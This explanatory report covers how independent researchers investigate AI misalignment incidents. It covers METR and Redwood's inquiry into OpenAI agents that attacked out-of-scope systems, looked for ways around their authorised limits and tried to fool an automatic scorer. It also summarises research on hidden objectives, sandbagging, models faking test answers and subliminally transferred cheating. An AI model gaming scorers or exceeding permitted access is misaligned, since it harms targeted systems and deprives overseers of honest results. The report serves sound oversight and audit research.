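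In a new test, OpenAI found that attacks on out-of-scope systems could fall to less than a hundredth of their usual rate when it replaced its plain research prompts with a commercial product's system prompt and surrounding software. Because it changed the prompt and the software together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because OpenAI left the agents' actual prompt out of its report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

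### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside team's six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The team, two METR employees and one from Redwood, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any cooperation between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. They agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards,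 its own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

Outside investigators can't easily tell what a developer has not shown them. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues checked this selection against a separate record, a copy of the agents' message board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the matching transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

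It then invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board and which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. This time Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity. Under the original plan of a single two-day visit, the team would have based its conclusions on less than a third of what the agents did.

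With the larger set, the team could establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model.

The team also disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI said they were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the reasoning traces that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had read the team's draft, but the team did not see OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August. The disagreement matters in practice because hiding the solutions better will not stop agents whose target is the scorer.

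Wijk and colleagues also examined the agents' instructions, which bear on a dispute about who or what caused the incident. Mitchell, one of the experts Scientific American consulted, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who set up such tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, replies in effect that agents at several developers have repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised. The instructions support Hobbhahn on this point. They allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness in each target, and the agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. But this doesn't refute Mitchell, since people also chose to set tasks that might be impossible and to run the agents without the usual safeguards.

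The team could not run the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, and it was possible only because nobody else had the weights. But it meant the team couldn't restart the model partway through the logged events, a method Anthropic had used with Claude. Wijk and colleagues could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't test whether it would have joined if its task had been solvable. Their answer to the question about ExploitGym, that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat, is therefore based on transcripts rather than an experiment.

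The team of three also could not read all the evidence, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate deception but are not confident that they would have noticed it. Hugging Face had no such conflict of interest when it used GLM-5.2, because that model played no part in the attack.

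### The access METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a more ambitious plan titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way, and misalignment means an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. METR wants companies to log misalignment incidents routinely and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

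According to The Decoder's summary of the plan, investigators would first ask which models were involved in the misbehaviour, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for the root cause, asking whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would remove the cause.

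To answer these questions, METR asks for five kinds of access:

- running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- running classifiers over the training data
- for the most thorough inquiries, ablations that remove parts of the training data

A classifier here is a language model instructed to read training records and flag, for instance, each attempt by an agent to get around a restriction. Investigators could count the flagged cases to see how often similar incidents occurred in training. An ablation could then show whether the flagged examples had made any difference. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months and suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts.

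The inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind. Six of its seven questions correspond closely to ones in the plan, but none is about how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI answered that question itself. It engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it doesn't say that they examined the training runs. METR and Redwood therefore had no chance to check the claim that rewards had encouraged the behaviour, and that claim matters most for preventing a repetition.

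### Access by invitation

Critics object that a team whose access depends on a developer's goodwill cannot be independent. OpenAI chose the dates and had to agree to the questions. It could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the team had to paraphrase others, and it withheld some details of how it trained and used the research model. METR took no payment, but it accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

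Wijk and colleagues concede part of the objection. They write that they knew they risked discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement when they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

METR's team accepted the terms for practical reasons. It has no power to demand evidence, as a public investigating body might, and a developer that regrets its openness can keep the next incident private. The team also sees value in getting involved while a company is still investigating. Events partly support this reasoning. OpenAI supplied more transcripts after the team wrote in its drafts that they were incomplete, so being free to tell readers about missing evidence probably gave the team some leverage. That leverage could improve its answers to the seven questions, but it did not give the team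 access to the training runs.

METR's other work shows how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, though it removed nothing. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Because METR had secured the right to disclose this, readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions.

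METR's inquiry into the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems has broader terms. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could help show whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern. It also allows its employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In late November 2026, METR's publications list showed no report from this inquiry, but the list was also missing some of METR's other reports.

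Anthropic's search for incidents in its own transcripts shows how much this kind of investigation depends on old records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the search could not have found that incident.

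### Which requests need a developer that answers

METR wrote its plan for companies that hold their models and can give investigators access to their files. If the developer of an open-weight model has closed or lost interest, an investigator would have to look elsewhere for most of the same evidence.

| METR's request | What the team got at OpenAI | Open-weight model, developer gone |
|---|---|---|
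| Run the models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Anyone with a copy can do this |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board | Only from whoever ran the model, if they kept logs |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers | Only former staff who are willing to talk |
| Classifiers over training data | Out of scope | Only if the developer published the data or someone preserved it |
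| Ablations | Out of scope | Prompts are easy to change; removing training data requires the data or an early checkpoint |

Running the model is the one request that becomes easier with open weights, because nobody can cut off access to copies that people have already downloaded. An investigator could repeat an incident under as many conditions as the budget allows, but would still need the deployer's prompt, tools and settings to match the original conditions.

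Even a developer that still exists may not be able to help with transcripts, since it has none from copies that other people run. But it may be the only one to ask about the training records. Those records have to survive, and someone who understands them has to be willing to explain them. The visitors to OpenAI needed its staff to explain how the company had put the datasets together, even for the transcripts. METR's question about whether the planned countermeasures would work also assumes that someone is still planning countermeasures.

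## How much of the cause can be found from published weights and published data?

When a developer cannot or will not help, an investigator has to work from what the developer published, which for most open-weight models is little more than the weights. Researchers have tested how much investigators can learn from the weights by planting a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often the investigators succeed, which is rarely possible with a real incident.

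### Searching for a planted behaviour

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of this kind. The experimenters gave a model the objective of earning high reward scores by means its developers had not intended, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then searched for the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. *AuditBench* also describes a less successful test, in which some models deliberately did badly on exams. Sending prompts and reading the answers was not enough to tell which models were doing so.

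Four teams are too few to show which kind of access helps most, and people can't search the same model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built a set of models for it to examine. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour either with example conversations that displayed it or with invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, one of which explicitly penalised admissions. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

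The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could do besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have a helper model write many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
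| Have the target write the user's messages, with a helper model varying the set-up | 53.2% |
| Have a helper model write many opening words that the target's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Read transcripts and summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Push the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools run the model in ways that a chat product normally doesn't allow, without looking inside it. Anyone with the weights can do this. The tools also sometimes bring out material that resembles the training data. For example, some of the models favoured Anthropic researchers. When the agent had these models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated researchers from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on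 another. Someone investigating an incident usually knows the behaviour already, so such hints about the training data may be the most valuable result of an audit.

Success depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Models of the hardest type had been trained on example conversations and penalised for admitting to their behaviour, and on these no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a model that has gone wrong by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged from many parts of the training. But a stronger investigating model than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more.

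### Rerunning the model and looking inside it

The simplest use of the weights is to rerun the model on the original input from the incident. Since a model's output is normally partly random, the investigator does this many times and counts how often the behaviour occurs.

The method assumes that somebody kept the exact input. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 simple sums in many wordings. The model wrongly said no in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" An investigator who paraphrased the user's question could therefore conclude that there was no fault. Leaving out the system prompt can instead make a fault look more common than it was in use. Faults of this kind became much rarer when the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its own apps.

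The weights also let investigators read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent every token. One tool for interpreting them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can label, such as "AI governance". Some of the models in *AuditBench* argued against specific laws regulating AI. On one version, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 when a helper model wrote openings for the target's answers, which doesn't require reading activations.

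Someone must first build such tools for the model in question, and they can mislead. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed models' activations towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. The agent could also misread the right evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

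### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If a modifier has trained a published model further, an investigator can compare the two versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the comparison can reveal the subject of the extra training even when the modifier keeps its data secret.

They ran both versions on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the extra training. At each of the first five token positions, they took the activations from a middle layer and calculated the average difference:

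*δ* = average of (*h*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − *h*<sub>base</sub>)

Here *h* is the list of activations. Even on unrelated text, *δ* pointed to the subject of the extra training, though it should have been close to meaningless there if the training had only changed how the model handles, say, baking questions. The researchers translated *δ* into the words most associated with it, and for a model trained on false facts about baking, those words included "Culinary". They also added a multiple of *δ* to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, and its answers began to resemble the hidden training data.

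The method was tested on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that had the method's results and could put five prompts to both versions of a model identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on details. The agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so on 1%. For the false-fact models, a score of at least 4 meant naming specific facts.

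Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always leaning slightly towards baking, whatever the prompt. If they are right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. The kind of broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

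The method therefore works much better on a modifier's narrow training than on the original developer's post-training. It also needs a base model to compare against, though not necessarily the version the modifier started from. In a smaller test, the earlier, purely pretrained version worked about as well. In the pharmacy case, the comparison would probably show that the small company had trained the assistant on medical conversations. It would be much less likely to reveal a single wrong dose, because averaging brings out what the training examples have in common.

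Comparing versions can also help to show when a feature arose. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examined the matrix of weights that turns a model's final activations into scores for each possible token. This takes only a few lines of code and doesn't require running the model. In both the pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, the matrix contained groups of words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. This suggests that the groups date from pretraining or from the earlier step of choosing the model's list of tokens. But a group of related words in this matrix doesn't show that the model tends to use them, and Miyashita compared versions of only two small models.

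### Why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for some customers

The security company CrowdStrike used open weights to investigate a suspected fault in DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how testers gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only what its system prompt said about the customer. For example, the customer might be a financial institution or a healthcare provider, based in the United States, Taiwan or Tibet. The testers tried each task five times with each of 121 such descriptions, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

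With no such description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

Several controls make a testing error less likely. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, which rules out filters in DeepSeek's app or online service. It also gave the same prompts to models from Western companies. A language model graded the code. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and the model was right about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of cases. The size of the effect is less certain. There were 250 answers for each description, so the Tibet figure is based on 68 vulnerable ones. It also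 seems to be the largest increase among the 121 descriptions, and the largest of many measured effects tends to be an overestimate. But a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

CrowdStrike also used the weights to find the source of a related behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning trace and then answered with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike was running the model without any outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

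CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine how these behaviours got into the weights. Its hypothesis starts from Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek may have added training to comply, which could have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association could have worsened the code it wrote for them. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for those groups.

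This is plausible, but other explanations would predict the same results. The association might come from the pretraining text, or from a grader that gave low scores to helpful answers on political subjects. An outsider could narrow the possibilities somewhat by testing the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1, which is also published. If that model's code already got worse when the prompt mentioned Tibet, post-training could not be the whole cause. CrowdStrike doesn't report running this test. Even if it had found that the problem began in post-training, it would have needed DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples and reward scores to tell which part of post-training caused it.

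### How often developers publish the data

Most developers don't publish the records that would settle such a question. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. The share of downloads that went to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the fall reflects a change in what people download, since the 2022 figure includes many small models that classify text or images. Both figures are also shares of downloads, not of releases.

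Developers of open-weight models disclose somewhat more than developers of closed ones, but not enough more to help much. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, scored 26. According to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Published data can also be withdrawn, as when the publisher of the image dataset LAION-5B took it offline.

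### Tracing faults in Tülu 3 to its fine-tuning data

When the data is public, an investigator can search it for the source of a fault. Murray and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, which Ai2 made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 published the post-training data, including about 940,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, but Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data.

Murray and colleagues suspected that many odd behaviours come from accidental patterns in fine-tuning data. Developers assemble this data from separate collections, each meant to teach one thing. If the prompts in a programming collection happen to use unusually formal language, a model may learn that formal language is a request for code. The researchers built a search program, SURF, to find such faults and a second program, TURF, to trace them. TURF needs one prompt and the faulty answer to it, and works as follows:

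1. In advance, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the training data and ten of every answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings.
2. A language model describes the faulty answer in the same way, without knowing what is wrong with it. A second one, which does know, picks the descriptions that best capture the fault.
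3. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of answers in the training data.
4. It looks up the prompts that led to those answers and counts how many fall into each group. The feature of the faulty prompt whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when nobody had asked for it. TURF started from the description "provides extensive code examples", and 831 of the 1,000 matches belonged to prompts in the group for highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. A direct search of the data supported this link between formal vocabulary and code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single programming collection. This second check is important because TURF doesn't adjust its count for how common a feature is, so a feature that occurs throughout the data could also score highly.

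A low count can also be misleading. Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. The suspected trigger, a question about who created an AI model, had a count of only 212, but the dataset contained just 220 examples about the model's identity.

These counts are correlations, so the researchers retrained models to test some of them. Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples had this pattern, and the phrase followed 93% of prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. A model retrained on the same problems without the phrase never used it. This rules out pretraining as an independent source of the habit, even though nobody outside Meta can inspect the pretraining data.

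In another test, two parts of the training data contributed to the same fault. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 could reply that he had not invented it. About 250 training examples corrected false premises in questions of the same form, such as one about James Watt inventing the aeroplane. The model had apparently learned to reject questions because of their form. Removing these examples reduced the fault, as did adding questions of the same form with true premises. The 250 examples were part of a collection of about 11,000 that taught the model to disagree with users, and removing the rest of that collection reduced the fault further.

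Murray and colleagues searched only the supervised fine-tuning data. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 further after that stage, and its published checkpoints show that the later training strengthened some of the habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern. TURF could have traced OpenAI's goblins to the fine-tuning examples but not to the reward behind them.

Closed models have similar faults. SURF found unjustified contradictions in every closed model tested, but the researchers could not trace any of them without the developers' data.

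### Searching for matching text

Pretraining data is far larger than fine-tuning data, so having a language model describe every document would be very expensive. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the data for exact wording instead. It covers all the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier fully open model from Ai2. The largest version's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

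OLMoTrace uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows each one, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, the program can check the middle of the index, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat. Doubling the data adds about one step, so searching trillions of tokens takes a few dozen steps. From each position in a model's answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

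If the pharmacy's model had been OLMo 2, OLMoTrace might have quickly found a possible cause, such as a web page with the same wrong dose in the same words. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret a match as a cause. The model may have learned the figure from other documents that express it differently, and might give the same answer without that page. The documents also vary in relevance, and a language model rated the first one shown at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

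The search can also miss the true source if its wording is different. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables and functions in code snippets, which changes the text but not what the code does. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which often contained no changed name. On passages of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

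### Estimating the influence of each training example

An investigator would ideally know how the model would have behaved if a particular document had not been in its training data. Training it again without each document in turn would answer this, but for OLMo 2 it would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions, which researchers adapted from statistics, estimate the answer from a model that already exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

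*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*θ*\*, *z*′)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*θ*\*, *z*)

Here *z* is a training example, *z*′ is the output to explain, and *θ*\* are the finished weights. *L* is the loss, which is higher when the model gives a text a lower probability. The gradient ∇*L* measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The Hessian *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the finished weights, and the formula uses it to estimate how far the weights would have shifted without *z*. A large positive score means that removing *z* would make *z*′ less likely.

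The main difficulty is the size of *H*, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 10<sup>21</sup> numbers, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest ignores the curvature and compares the two gradients. Better ones estimate the curvature from a pass over the training data. A pass over a full pretraining collection takes about as much computing as pretraining did, so researchers usually score only a sample.

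The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training language models earlier. It estimates each example's effect separately, so it can miss the effect of a group. If a thousand web pages repeat the same wrong dose, removing any one of them may change nothing, although together they are the cause.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores point to the right examples anyway. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, from a training collection. They trained one small model on the full collection and another on the remaining sentences, and checked that only the first had learned the property. This showed that the removed sentences mattered, so a good method should give them high scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain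 the property, and the results varied with the method and the kind of property.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ordinary keyword search found documents stating a fact more reliably than TrackStar, a leading influence method. In another study they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents supporting the fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. The scores could still be right, since a model may learn a fact partly from documents that never state it. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several recent studies found only a weak match between influence scores and what happens when researchers remove or reweight the examples. An investigator can use the scores to choose which examples to test, but still has to remove or reweight those examples to see whether they matter.

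### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

TURF and OLMoTrace both assume that the text responsible for a behaviour is visibly related to it, which isn't always true. One exception is subliminal learning, discovered in 2025. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened when both models came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

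Dubiński and colleagues found that more than simple preferences can pass this way. They trained a teacher model to count letters in a text, had it answer unrelated questions, and trained a student model on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a modified version of the experiment. As a control for the first version, they trained another student on answers to the same questions from a model that had not been trained to count letters. That student scored 26.6%.

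They also made a teacher cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the board position, and had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained on these numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. An investigator could read every line of the cheating students' training data and find nothing about chess or cheating.

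Filtering or rewriting such data doesn't necessarily help. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins was passed on through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. The preference increased by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and by nearly as much when they contradicted the preference.

It is less clear how often this happens outside such experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their tests on two small open-weight models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model, trained on the output of a teacher model with a preference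 for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about favourite animals when the system prompt was the same as in training. With no system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% measured without this training.

The successful transfers in *Beyond Owls* also used LoRA, so they don't contradict this. If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning matters less for large developers, which can afford to train all the weights. It could still matter for derivative models, because many modifiers use LoRA to save money. It also depends on the prompt, which is another reason for deployers to keep copies of their prompts. An investigator who tested the wolf-loving model without its usual system prompt might find very little.

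Some methods can detect such a trait even though the text looks harmless. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes one that identified and blocked the transfer in experiments on a small Qwen model, without making the student worse at its task. Comparing a model with its base can also help. One of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues examined had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. The difference in activations pointed to cats so clearly that the agent identified the preference before asking the model any questions.

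That comparison reveals the trait but not where it came from. To find the source, an investigator would have to test the model that wrote the training data, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests, and so would need a record of which model wrote it.

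## Can an altered copy be traced to the model it came from?

When the pharmacy's assistant gives a wrong dose, an investigator has to work out which model to examine and whom to ask. The fault may lie with the original developer, the small company or the chain. If the small company merged two models by averaging their weights, the fault may come from either model or from the merge itself, and there may be a second original developer to ask. But often the only public account of a derivative model's origins is what the modifier chose to write on its download page, and some modifiers don't name the parent model.

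### How derivative models multiply

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) builds family trees from data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The lineage comes from tags on each model's page, such as the tag that names a fine-tune's base model, so the trees miss any parent that the uploader did not declare.

One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants: five fine-tunes and 13 quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. The remaining 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes. If whoever made one of those two fine-tunes introduced a fault, it could have spread to dozens of models whose users may have heard only of IBM.

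People use these later generations. Longpre and colleagues found that supervised fine-tunes received 21% of Hugging Face downloads and models with further pretraining 16%. Models that had been changed at least twice received 7%.

Documentation tends to get thinner with each generation of derivatives. The parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Among some 320,000 parent–child pairs, 15% of the children had a different licence from the parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of its terms. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of Gemma's terms. Laufer and colleagues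 note that some of these changes may breach the original terms. The changes also remove a clue that an investigator could use to identify the parent.

### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them directly instead of relying on the model card. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while an altered copy starts with another model's finished weights and keeps much of their structure after further training.

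The test relies on the hidden units in each layer, small calculating elements that have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle them, together with their connections, without changing the model's output. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no reason to resemble unit 17 in an independently trained model, but it usually does resemble unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy. For two models with the same architecture, the test works as follows:

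1. In one layer, compare every unit of the first model with every unit of the second, and pair them up so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
2. Calculate the rank correlation *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> / (*h*(*h*<sup>2</sup> − 1)), where *h* is the number of units and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference in position between the two units in pair *i*. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, *r* is 1. If the pairing is random, *r* is close to 0.
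3. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs, which cleanly separated them from the 141 unrelated ones. The test also linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2, even though Llemma's developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount in its original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

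Similar training data doesn't cause the test to report a false match. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the test did not link them.

Someone altering a model could defeat the basic version of the test by shuffling the model's units. A more robust version pairs the units twice, using two sets of activations that any harmless shuffle should rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. This version still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch, but unlike the basic version, it doesn't guarantee exact p-values. It can also compare individual layers, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

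Neither version can show whether one matching model descends from the other or both descend from a third. If the pharmacy's model matches another company's fine-tune of Llama, the small company may have started from that fine-tune, or both companies may have started from Llama. In the second case, the other company had nothing to do with the incident. Release dates can help, since a model is unlikely to descend from one that came out later.

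### Comparing the answers

Many deployers offer a model only as a service and don't reveal its weights. For such cases, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare what the models write. They give the suspect and a candidate parent the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", which have no obvious next word. They then calculate how often both models choose the same next token:

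*μ* = (number of prompts with the same next token) / (number of prompts)

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers calculate the same rate between the suspect and a set of control models. They name the candidate as the parent only if its rate is significantly higher than every control model's. When they compare more models, they set a stricter threshold for each comparison to keep the overall risk of a chance finding at 5%.

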